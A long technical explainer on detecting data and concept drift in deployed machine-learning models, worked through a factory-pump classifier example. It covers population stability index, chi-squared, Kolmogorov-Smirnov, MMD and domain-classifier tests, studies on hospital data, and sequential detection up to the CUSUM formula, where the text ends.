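# Detecting Drift in Deployed Machine-Learning Systems with Statistical Monitoring, Redundant Models and Digital Twins

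## What drift is and what a monitor compares

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to past data. After deployment, the function usually stays the same while the data, the correct answers and the equipment around it keep changing. *Drift* is a change over time, relative to a chosen reference, in the data, the correct answers, the model's behaviour or the system's surroundings. Much drift is harmless. *Harmful drift* worsens performance by more than a stated tolerance, and engineers monitor deployed models mainly to find it early.

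Most of what follows uses the example of a factory with a few hundred pumps. A classifier uses a pump's temperature and vibration to predict whether the pump needs maintenance. A mechanic then opens the pump and determines the correct answer, called the *label*, but often not until weeks later.

### Three ways the data can move

Write X for the readings and Y for the label, with Y = 1 for a pump that needs maintenance. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of readings and label. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, count any change in it as drift: the distribution at time t differs from the distribution at time u. To say what kind of change it is, one splits the joint distribution into factors, which is possible in two ways:

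P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Here P(X) is how often each reading occurs, and P(Y|X) is how likely a pump with given readings is to need maintenance. P(Y) is the share of all pumps that need maintenance, and P(X|Y) is how often each reading occurs among pumps that need maintenance and among those that don't.

In an invented example, pump readings fall into two groups, high and normal. In a satisfactory month, 20% of readings are high. Of the pumps with high readings, 60% need maintenance, compared with 5% of those with normal readings. The classifier flags every high reading and is right 88% of the time. We can now change one factor at a time.

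- *Covariate shift*: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. A rush of orders makes the pumps run harder, so 40% of readings are high, but a high reading still means what it meant before.
- *Label shift*: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. A bad batch of bearings doubles the share of faulty pumps from 16% to 32%, while each faulty pump runs as hot and as rough as faulty pumps always did.
- *Concept drift*: P(Y|X) changes, whether or not P(X) does. The factory fits a new seal that can leak without shaking the pump, and 15% of the pumps with normal readings now need maintenance.

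| | Satisfactory month | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readings that are high | 20% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Faulty pumps among high readings | 60% | 60% | 79% | 60% |
| Faulty pumps among normal readings | 5% | 5% | 12% | 15% |
| Faulty pumps overall | 16% | 27% | 32% | 24% |
| Classifier's accuracy | 88% | 81% | 86% | 80% |

Under covariate shift, accuracy falls because more pumps are in the group where the rule errs most, even though the rule is as suitable as before. Under concept drift, the top row does not change, so unlabelled readings cannot reveal the loss of accuracy, however many are collected.

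The label-shift column also shows that the categories overlap, because the probability that a high reading indicates a fault changed there too, from 60% to 79%. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) starts from Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)/P(X), which explains why this usually happens. If faults become more common and faulty pumps give the same readings as before, a high reading is more likely to indicate a fault. Webb and colleagues give an example in which a change in P(Y|X) causes a change in P(X|Y). Two products sell equally well and have equal defect rates, and the maker halves the defect rate of one of them. The maker has changed only P(Y|X) directly, but P(X|Y) changes as a result, because that product's share of all defects drops from a half to a third.

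The names for kinds of drift vary from paper to paper, which causes confusion. Webb and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y) and complain that the field applies its terms inconsistently. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for a change in P(Y|X) when the distribution of inputs stays the same. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) uses "label drift" for a shift in the model's own predictions, which is different from a shift in the frequency of correct answers. A buyer whose vendor promises to detect concept drift should ask which definition the vendor is using.

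### Changes in the software and in the machine

A system can get worse while P(X,Y) stays the same. An engineer might install a new version of the classifier, or raise the cut-off at which it flags a pump, and the outputs would change even though the pumps had not changed. Someone might also edit the data pipeline, the programs that carry readings from sensor to model, so that temperatures start to arrive in Fahrenheit. Naveed and colleagues, who reviewed 136 works on monitoring, list missing values, wrong formats and pipeline bugs separately from changes in distribution.

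Pipeline faults may matter more than they seem to. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) tracked four clinical prediction systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months and examined which factors accompanied their decline. A larger share of missing inputs was clearly associated with worse risk estimates in all four systems (standardised coefficients from −0.21 to −0.42), while shifts in patient demographics had almost no association (−0.03 to −0.06). These associations come from a single site and do not establish that missing data caused the decline.

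The machine itself can also change. Bearings wear, or a fitter replaces a temperature sensor with one that reads three degrees high. A physical change like this usually appears in the data as several statistical kinds of drift at once. The new sensor raises the recorded temperatures, which looks like covariate shift, but P(Y|X) also changes because a recorded 80 degrees now comes from a pump at 77. A test that detects a change in the inputs therefore doesn't identify the cause, and the cause determines whether to retrain the classifier or fix the sensor.

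Drift also differs in pace. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, call drift abrupt when one distribution replaces another at once, as with the swapped sensor. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist while the share of data from the new one grows, as happens if the factory refits its pumps one by one over a year. They call drift incremental when a single distribution changes continuously, as with the readings of one pump as it wears, though many writers class this as gradual drift too. Webb and colleagues define abrupt drift by a maximum duration that the analyst must choose.

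Recurring drift is the return of an earlier distribution. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) gives the example of public transport on working days and at weekends, and for the pumps it would be summer heat. Not everyone counts this as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) treats a foreseeable season as part of the concept, and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) discusses an added condition that a new pattern must persist, which rules out momentary disturbances. In practice, whether July counts as drift depends on the reference sample. It does if the sample comes from January, but mostly doesn't if the sample covers the whole year, though a monitor using such a broad sample may also miss a real fault that produces data like July's.

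### How often models get worse

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, made an early attempt to measure ageing across many models. They paired each of four standard regression methods (penalised linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) with each of 32 datasets, giving 128 pairs. The datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, 11 share prices, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and the weather in Basel. They then simulated deployment 20,000 times. For each run, they picked a random date, trained the model on data from the year before, tested it on data from days or months later, and divided the later mean squared error by the error at training time. A ratio near 1 means that the model did not age.

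They observed degradation in 91% of the pairs. This figure does not show that nine in ten deployed models fail, though people sometimes cite it that way. Airports and shares make up 26 of the 32 datasets, so the pairs are far from independent. The team chose datasets with long, complete records and no abrupt changes in the target, and kept only pairs that predicted well at the start. They did not retrain any models, and the paper gives no numerical rule for when a pair counts as degraded. Some of these choices probably raise the figure and others lower it. For instance, leaving out abrupt changes removes the cases where we would most expect a model to fail.

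The patterns are more useful than the percentage. Some models stayed accurate for years. On the weather data, the neural network was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while linear regression stayed accurate throughout. A network trained on only three months of weather data showed a stronger yearly cycle in its errors than one trained on a full year. Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon that data drift can trigger but not wholly explain. That seems too strong, because if P(X,Y) did not change, the expected error of a fixed model would not change either, however old the model was. Screening the target for abrupt jumps also does not rule out slow changes or changes in P(Y|X). The experiment does support the narrower claim that the same drift can make one model much less accurate and leave another accurate.

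There is a subtler problem with comparing a model's error in two periods, which is that the later period may simply be harder or easier. *TabReD* (2024), a collection of industrial datasets, includes a credit dataset on which error can fall over time because the target itself becomes less noisy, although a freshly trained model would have done better still. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) handles this by setting the old model against a new one on the same year's data. Its measure uses the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, for which 0.5 is guessing:

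ageing effect = (AUC of new model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5)

If a newly trained model scores 0.80 and the old one scores 0.74, the old one has lost 0.06 of a possible 0.30, or a fifth of its useful skill.

Later work has covered more cases but has not produced a general rate. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained a broad range of neural networks on data up to successive dates and tested them on later periods. On a century of American school portraits, accuracy was 7 to 14 points lower on future years, and the convolutional networks that scored highest at training time lost the most. When sorting scientific abstracts by subject, most models lost only about 3 points on an AUC-based score. The study used benchmarks rather than deployed systems and included no formal significance tests.

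The evidence from systems in use is mixed. Kopanitsa's four hospital systems all declined although their models were unchanged. The AUC of one fell from 0.86 to 0.79 and that of another only from 0.84 to 0.82, and in all four the predicted risks moved away from the observed frequencies. By contrast, *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* reports no measurable decline over ten months for a model that predicts how long operations will last. In a retrospective test in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a mortality model trained on 2008 data still reached an AUC of 0.85 on patients from 2018, compared with 0.88 for the best training year.

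In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that ranks more than five million US veterans by their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. They found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. By 2020 the score's precision, meaning the share of flagged patients who were admitted or died, had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%. Over the same years, the outcome had also become rarer, falling from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%. The threshold flags the top tenth of patients every year, and it caught about 48% of the true cases in both 2016 and 2020, so the rarer outcome accounts for almost the whole fall in precision. The score sorted patients about as well as before, but someone monitoring precision alone would have wrongly concluded that it had got worse at doing so.

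### The parts of a monitor

Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US regulator include a plan for surveillance after deployment. Such a plan needs five things, however elaborate the statistics. For the pumps they might be these:

- The *reference*: the 20% of readings that were high in the satisfactory month.
- The *measured signal*: the share of high readings among this week's 500.
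- The *comparator*, which sets the signal against the reference and measures the difference. Here it is a subtraction.
- The *threshold*: the difference beyond which the monitor raises an alarm.
- The *response*: a message to an engineer, extra inspections, or a return to maintenance by the calendar.

Dolin and colleagues write the most important kind of drift, a loss of performance, as a hypothesis test. Let M₀ be performance before deployment, M₁ performance now, and τ the largest loss that the user will accept. The null hypothesis is M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, and the monitor rejects it when a test statistic exceeds a critical value c. The people who run the pumps should set τ, because it depends on how much harm is acceptable. The critical value c, which is easily confused with τ, sets how much evidence an alarm requires.

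A monitor can go wrong by raising an alarm when nothing has changed (a *false alarm*), by never raising one when something has (a *missed change*), or by raising it late. The time or number of cases between the change and the alarm is the *detection delay*. With a fixed amount of data, improving one of these usually worsens another. If the pump monitor raises an alarm whenever the weekly share differs from 20% by more than 2 points, chance alone will set it off in about one week in four. Widening the threshold to 5 points reduces false alarms to about one week in 200. But if the true share rises to 23%, the narrow threshold detects the change in a week and a half on average, while the wide one takes between seven and eight weeks. If the factory replaces its pumps' filters every month, which removes the evidence, the wide threshold will often miss the change altogether.

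Cerqueira and colleagues score detectors by fixing a window around each known change. An alarm inside the window is correct, an alarm outside it is false, and a window without an alarm is a miss. They average the delay only over the changes a detector caught, so a detector that catches one easy change instantly and misses nine others gets a very short average delay. The delay therefore has to be read together with the number of misses. This scoring requires knowing when each change happened, which operators of real systems seldom know. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore shuffle real data to break up any existing drift, then insert artificial changes at chosen points.

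Most of the differences between the methods in later sections come from the reference they use. Past data show how readings, labels and errors were distributed while the system worked well. A second model gives another answer to the same case, which an engineer can compare with the first without waiting for the mechanic. A digital twin, a computational model of one particular pump updated with live measurements, gives the temperature and vibration that this pump should show now.

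## Comparing live data with a reference sample

A stored sample of past readings is the easiest reference to keep, and comparing live readings with it requires no labels. The comparison reduces the two samples to one number, which grows as they differ more. It is hard to know how large that number gets when nothing has changed, since two samples from the same pumps never match exactly.

### Counting readings in bins

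The *population stability index* (PSI) comes from consumer credit. Banks use it to check whether current borrowers resemble the ones on whom they built a scoring model. The analyst cuts the range of a variable into B bins and records the share of the reference sample in each bin (pᵢ) and the share of the live sample (qᵢ). Then:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Both factors are positive when a bin's share rises and negative when it falls, so no term can be negative and changes in different bins can't cancel out. An empty bin makes the logarithm infinite, so analysts drop such bins or merge them with their neighbours.

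Suppose an engineer sets four temperature bins so that each holds a quarter of the reference readings, and this week's readings run hotter:

| Temperature bin | Reference | Live | Difference | ln(live/reference) | Term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hottest | 25% | 35% | +0.10 | 0.336 | 0.034 |
| Second | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 25% | 22% | −0.03 | −0.128 | 0.004 |
| Coolest | 25% | 18% | −0.07 | −0.329 | 0.023 |
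| PSI | | | | | 0.060 |

Practitioners customarily take no action when the PSI is below 0.1, investigate when it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and may rebuild the model when it is above 0.25. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these cut-offs to a 1994 work by Lewis, who did not make them depend on sample size. Under these cut-offs, the engineer would take no action on the pumps.

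Whether that is sensible depends on how many readings there are. If both samples come from the same distribution, with n readings in one and m in the other, chance alone gives an average PSI of about

(B − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

With four bins and 100 readings in each sample, an unchanged factory would produce an average of 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, the same as the engineer's result. With 10,000 readings in each sample, the average would be 0.0006, so the engineer's result would be a hundred times what chance would produce on average.

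PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. Potgieter and colleagues treat the reference shares as fixed, which removes the 1/m term. With 100 readings in each sample, PSI exceeds 0.1 by chance about one time in six and 0.25 about one time in 170. With 10,000 in each, any value above 0.0016 is significant at the 5% level, so a highly significant change can still fall far below the 0.1 cut-off.

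Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples at each of several sizes and counted how often PSI reached 0.25. With ten bins and 50 borrowers, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples even though nothing had changed. When the true PSI was 0.1, it reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 borrowers but only 0.03% of samples of 500. They treat the 0.03% as a failure to respond to a moderate change. But on Lewis's scale, a true PSI of 0.1 is just high enough to warrant investigation, so I think the problem is the small samples, where noise would have triggered a rebuild more than half the time.

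The cut-offs are therefore a passable measure of how big a change is when the samples are large enough for chance to add little, but they are not evidence that anything has changed. Yurdakul (2018) similarly complained in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that people use the cut-offs without reference to the rates of false alarms and missed changes.

Potgieter and colleagues suggest first choosing a tolerance δ, the largest change in any bin's share that the user is willing to ignore, and then testing whether the actual change exceeds it. δ plays the same role for inputs as the tolerated performance loss τ in the previous section. However, their recommended formula makes δ shrink as the sample grows, which keeps the test's mathematical approximation valid. In their example with 10,000 borrowers and 20 equal bins, δ is 0.15 of a percentage point, or about 15 borrowers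 in a bin of 500, a change few banks would care about. An engineer with plenty of data would do better to choose δ based on the consequences of a change that size and find the critical value by simulation.

Pearson's *chi-squared test* uses the same bins and comes with a false-alarm rate attached. It compares the count O in each cell of a table (two samples by B bins) with the count E that one would expect if both samples had the same distribution:

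X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

With 100 readings a side, the hottest bin holds 25 old readings and 35 new ones, so the expected count E is 30 for each. The four bins together give X² = 3.0, well below the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 10,000 readings a side in the same proportions, X² is 300. Dividing the PSI of 0.060 by 0.02 also gives 3.0, because for modest changes the two measures differ almost only in scale. The engineer would need about 360 readings a side to detect this change four times in five.

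### Tests that need no bins

Binning discards information about where in a bin each reading fell. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test* avoids this by using the cumulative distribution F(z), the share of readings at or below z, and taking the largest gap between the two samples:

Z = max over z of |F_reference(z) − F_live(z)|

In the temperature example, the gap at the bin edges reaches 10 percentage points. To be significant at the 5% level, the gap has to exceed about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sample sizes. That is 19 points with 100 readings in each sample and 1.9 points with 10,000. The KS test is weak at the extremes of a distribution. If faults appear only among the hottest 1% of readings, doubling the share of readings in that range changes the gap by only one point. When rare events matter, Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson-Darling test, which gives the tails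 more weight.

KS and PSI have a more serious gap when applied to one variable at a time, because they miss changes in how variables relate to each other. Suppose temperature and vibration normally rise together, and a wiring mistake pairs each pump's temperature with its neighbour's vibration. The distribution of each variable stays the same, but the classifier receives meaningless combinations.

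*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole combinations. It needs a kernel k, a formula that scores the similarity of two cases. A common choice is k(a,b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for distant ones, with σ often set to the median distance between cases. Writing x for reference cases and y for live ones:

MMD² = average k(x,x′) + average k(y,y′) − 2 × average k(x,y)

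If the samples have the same distribution, a live case is on average as similar to a reference case as to another live case, and MMD² is close to zero. After the wiring mistake, hot pumps with little vibration have few near neighbours in the reference sample. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the reference sample, 0.56 within the live sample and 0.53 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.56 − 2 × 0.53 = 0.10.

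To judge whether 0.10 is large, the analyst pools all the cases, then shuffles them into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes MMD², perhaps 999 times. If 12 shuffles give 0.10 or more, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. The method compares every case with every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size.

An analyst can also train a *domain classifier* to distinguish reference data from live data. The analyst labels reference cases 0 and live cases 1, trains on half of each sample, and tests on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 200 held-out cases, evenly split, at least 115 must be classified correctly for the result to be significant at the 5% level. The classifier also ranks the live cases by how unlike the reference they appear, so the engineer can inspect the most unusual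 ones first.

In *Disentangled Latent Space-based Drift Detection for Efficient Model Monitoring in Edge MLOps*, Luys and Verbeke describe a streaming version called D3, which signals drift when the classifier's AUC exceeds a threshold and then refills the reference with recent data. D3 updates its classifier at every step, which strains a small computer attached to a machine. Their alternative compresses each reading and measures its distance from the centre of a known cluster. They report that it was more accurate than D3 and used less memory and processing power on data from a motor-bearing rig.

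### Reducing images and text to a few numbers

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. An analyst who ran a KS test on each and wanted an overall false-alarm rate of 5% would, with the usual Bonferroni correction, report drift only if at least one p-value fell below 0.05/3,072, or about 0.000016. MMD can compare whole images instead, but in thousands of dimensions the distances between pairs of cases become nearly equal, so the kernel distinguishes poorly between near and far. Text must first be converted into numbers, usually by a language model that turns each document into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers, and the same difficulties follow.

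Analysts therefore reduce each case to a few numbers before testing. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) keeps the directions along which the reference data vary most. An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, and the analyst keeps the compressed version. Luys and Verbeke describe DriftLens, a system that takes embeddings from the deployed model itself, reduces them with PCA, and measures the distance between the old and new distributions, overall and for each predicted class. Any reduction can miss drift, because a change confined to the discarded directions leaves the remaining numbers unchanged.

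The deployed classifier already reduces each input to a few numbers, its predicted probabilities. *Black-box shift detection* compares the distribution of these outputs in live data with that in the reference period. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) builds on an earlier proof by Lipton and others that, under pure label shift, this comparison loses no information about the shift, provided the classifier's confusion matrix (the table of how often it gives each answer for each true class) is invertible.

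The pump example shows why. The classifier flags 75% of faulty pumps and 9.5% of healthy ones. Under label shift those rates stay fixed, so the share of pumps flagged depends only on the share that are faulty:

- 16% faulty: 0.16 × 75% + 0.84 × 9.5% = 20% flagged
- 32% faulty: 0.32 × 75% + 0.68 × 9.5% = 30% flagged

A change in the share of faulty pumps must therefore change the share flagged, unless the classifier flags faulty and healthy pumps at the same rate. With two classes, this is what it means for the confusion matrix to be non-invertible. The proof does not cover other kinds of drift. For example, when the new seals made faults more common among pumps with normal readings, the classifier still flagged 20% of pumps.

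### How many cases detection takes

*Failing Loudly* was an early side-by-side comparison of these methods, and later studies copy its design. Rabanser and colleagues used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They altered the test set by adding noise to the images, rotating, shifting and zooming them, removing examples of one class, or making small adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of the changes and applied them to 10%, 50% or all of the images. They then recorded how often each method raised an alarm at the 5% level, averaged over all the changes and five random splits of the data.

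| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier's output probabilities, KS tests | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | not run |
| Classifier's final answers only, chi-squared test | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
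| Domain classifier | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The output probabilities did best overall, even for changes that were not label shift. Using only the final answers cut the detection rate by more than half at 100 images. The domain classifier did badly on small samples, presumably because it has to use half of each sample for training.

These averages depend heavily on which changes the team chose to simulate. Using the output probabilities, they detected the strongest rotations and zooms in 70% of runs with 100 images, but the faintest noise in only 10% of runs with 10,000. Removing examples of one digit or object class is close to pure label shift, the case the proof covers. The proof shows that such a change must leave a trace in the outputs, but not how many cases are needed to detect it. The team detected these removals in only 7% of runs with 100 images and 70% of runs with 10,000.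 Each class makes up about a tenth of the data, so even removing one entirely changes the mix only modestly.

Rabanser and colleagues also detected a shift they had not introduced, between MNIST's standard training and test images. Everyone had assumed this split was random. The domain classifier pointed to the digit 6, and on inspection the training sixes leaned slightly further to the right than the test sixes. The difference was statistically significant (KS test, p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but the team judged it harmless to the digit classifier.

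COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects from all sides, gave a similar result. The team used views from 0 to 175 degrees as the reference and views from 180 to 355 degrees as the new data. They detected the change easily, and the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

One proposed way to separate harmful changes from harmless ones is to label only the cases that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, then check the deployed model on them. This took between a hundredth and a thousandth as many labels as the full sample. The method probably exaggerates the damage when only part of the data has changed, because it selects the cases least like the reference.

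### Results on hospital data

Clean benchmark images with artificial damage are an easy test for drift detection. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Ontario. They monitored a classifier designed to detect 14 conditions, applying MMD to a compressed version of each image, to the classifier's outputs, and to both together.

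The combined test detected the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020, after a delay, but the classifier's AUC, averaged over the 14 conditions, barely changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift in the data. That is true, but the stable AUC could also suggest that the alarm was needless. I don't think the AUC shows whether the alarm was needed. COVID-19 was not among the 14 conditions, so the average could not directly reflect a failure to recognise it. The "correct" answers also came from a program that extracted them from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic could have disturbed that process too.

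They also simulated changes in the mix of patients by replacing part of the live sample with images from a single group. Detecting these changes required large samples. When they added male patients, the combined test with 4,000 images in each sample became significant only once they had replaced 40% of the live images, and with 500 in each it never came close to significance. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

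Sensitivity also varied between groups for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. Replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, while for patients over 65 it took 30%. Group size partly explains this difference. Young patients made up 6% of the population, so the 5% replacement nearly doubled their share, whereas the 30% replacement only raised the share of older patients from 62% to 73%. But an increase in inpatients, the most common class of patient, was easier to detect than an increase in the rarer outpatients, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. A hospital relying on such a monitor would be better protected against changes in some groups than in others.

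Kore and colleagues note that input monitoring is useful even when labels arrive promptly. Suppose mechanics inspect 100 pumps a month, always 20 with high readings and 80 with normal ones, because that used to be the mix in the factory. If the true share of high readings rises to 40%, the classifier's accuracy falls from 88% to 81%, but its accuracy on the inspected pumps stays at 88%. An engineer monitoring the inputs would see the change and know to redraw the inspection sample.

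Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used health records rather than images. Their model predicted whether each of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals would die within two weeks. After testing several combinations of methods on artificial changes to the data, they chose to apply MMD to the model's outputs.

They detected differences between age groups, between patients admitted from nursing homes or acute care and other patients, and between types of hospital. They also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. The blood-test changes, which were detected without labels, substantially reduced the model's performance for some groups. For patients with respiratory disease, AUC fell by 0.12.

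The monitor raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which is used to diagnose heart attacks. Subasri and colleagues report no loss of performance from that switch, so an alarm may not have been needed. More worryingly, they found no shift when they compared the whole COVID-19 period with the time before it, although a 14-day moving window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. Pooling the months had diluted a short, sharp change until it was undetectable. A shorter window, however, means fewer cases per test and more tests. The next section covers how to control false alarms in repeated testing.

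They also report that retraining the model after each alarm from the monitor improved AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with not retraining it. That figure is hard to believe because AUC cannot exceed 1, so without retraining the model's AUC would have had to fall to 0.56 or below, little better than guessing.

### Needless alarms and missed changes

The pump example shows that the size of an input change is only loosely related to how much the model's performance suffers. In the table, readings are grouped into two bins, high and normal. The table covers the scenarios from the previous section and adds a quiet month in which few pumps run hard.

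| Scenario | Readings that are high | PSI | Classifier's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfactory month | 20% | 0 | 88% |
| Rush of orders (covariate shift) | 40% | 0.20 | 81% |
| Bad bearings (label shift) | 30% | 0.05 | 86% |
| New seals (concept drift) | 20% | 0 | 80% |
| Quiet month | 5% | 0.23 | 93% |

The quiet month has the largest population stability index (PSI) and the best accuracy. The new seals reduce accuracy the most but leave PSI at zero, because they changed only P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs.

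*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that isolates needless alarms unusually well. The team took two existing chest X-ray classifiers. Each converts an image into 1,024 internal numbers, which its last layer combines into scores for different conditions. Because there are far more internal numbers than scores, some changes to the internal numbers cancel out completely in the last layer. The team made six such changes. Every score stayed the same to within about 4 parts in 100 trillion, so the changes could not have harmed the predictions.

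MMD raised an alarm all six times when applied to the internal numbers, reduced to 64 by PCA, but never when applied to the scores for five conditions. The alarms were statistically correct, since the distribution had changed, but they were no use for telling whether the diagnoses had got worse.

The team then distorted real images in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and changes of brightness. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the score monitor in 52%, while both had false-alarm rates of 3% to 7% on unaltered images. But the internal monitor's readings were a poor guide to how much a distortion damaged the predictions. Badea and colleagues measured this damage mainly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the condition is present, 0 if not). Estimates of how much the Brier score worsened had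 a typical error of 0.007 when based on the average change in the predicted probabilities. Estimates based on the internal monitor were no more accurate than assuming that each kind of distortion did the average damage of the other kinds, which gave an error of 0.015.

The Brier score is computed from the predicted probabilities, which favors output monitoring. When the team measured damage by the loss of AUC instead, the internal monitor gave better forecasts, so output monitoring is not better in general.

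The internal monitor, supposedly the more sensitive of the two, missed some harmful changes. In a follow-up with two other network designs, the team added constants of different sizes to the scores. The two larger constants made the Brier score worse in both networks. The score monitor raised an alarm in all four of these cases, and the internal monitor in none. So each monitor detected changes that the other missed.

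The experiment's distortions were artificial, each alarm test used only 200 images on each side of the comparison, and the two main classifiers had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that the team had set in advance. However, the cancelling changes don't depend on how good the classifier is, and they gave the same result in the follow-up networks, which did meet the minimum.

Dolin and colleagues conclude that engineers should run two separate tests, one for a change in the data and one for a loss of performance, and use the first to decide when to run the second. This reduces the number of labels needed, but the engineer still has to check some labels when no alarm has sounded, because otherwise the new seals would go unnoticed indefinitely.

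### Cases that are not independent

All the p-values in this section assume that the cases in each sample are independent draws from one distribution, but machine data rarely meet this assumption. Jourdan's thesis, *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes* (2024), identifies this as a reason standard two-sample tests fail in factories.

Suppose each sample holds 10,000 temperature readings, but they come from 100 pumps that each reported 100 nearly identical values. The sample carries little more information than 100 independent readings. Chance alone will produce an average PSI of about 0.06 rather than 0.0006, and an engineer who enters 10,000 into the formula as the sample size will get an alarm almost every week. Averaging each pump's readings first, or keeping each pump's readings together when shuffling in the permutation test, removes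 most of the problem.

A live sample can also differ from the reference because it covers only one of the reference's many operating conditions. A week in which every pump runs at full speed will differ from a year of mixed running, even though the pumps have run that way before. Jourdan's remedy is to localise the reference before running the test, so that full-speed readings would be compared only with earlier full-speed readings. The monitor then stops responding to changes in workload, which may be what lowers accuracy, so the mix of operating conditions is worth tracking separately.

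The same problem is harder to fix in medicine. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of software that screens for diabetic eye disease. The maker validates it on patients from many sites with many types of camera, but a hospital then uses it mainly on one subgroup, perhaps people photographed with poor equipment. Every live image resembles some of the reference images, so comparing the two samples reveals little, even though accuracy in that subgroup may be far below the published average. If the hospital records the camera and the patient group, a simple chi-squared test will reveal the change, but often nobody has recorded these attributes or even knows which ones matter.

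## Detecting a change as the data arrive

The tests in the previous section compare two finished samples, but data from a factory keep arriving. An engineer who runs a test every morning at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, even if the pumps never change. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after two weeks and 95% after two months. The expected number of false alarms in a year is about 18.

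Pooling all the data since January and testing the pool each morning delays false alarms but doesn't prevent them. The running average fluctuates around its true value, and with enough tests it will cross any fixed significance threshold. A stricter threshold works for a limited period. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a year below 5%, the engineer could test each day's data at a significance level of 0.05/365, which raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to 3.8. But each test uses only one day's data, so a modest change could last for months without crossing that threshold.

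Methods built for streams accumulate evidence from case to case and offer one of two guarantees about false alarms. One concerns the *average run length*, the mean number of cases between false alarms when nothing has changed. The other limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that no detector can offer both, because a detector with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. A detector with a 95% chance of never raising one therefore has an infinite average run length. They also warn that a detector can have a long average run length and still often raise a false alarm in the first week, if it runs for decades the rest of the time.

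### The cumulative sum

The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM), which Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence for a change case by case and never lets the total fall below zero. Write p₀(x) for the probability of an observation x before the change and p₁(x) for its probability afterwards. Then:

S₀ = 0

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₙ) / p₀(xₙ)))

The monitor raises an alarm when Sₙ reaches a threshold h.

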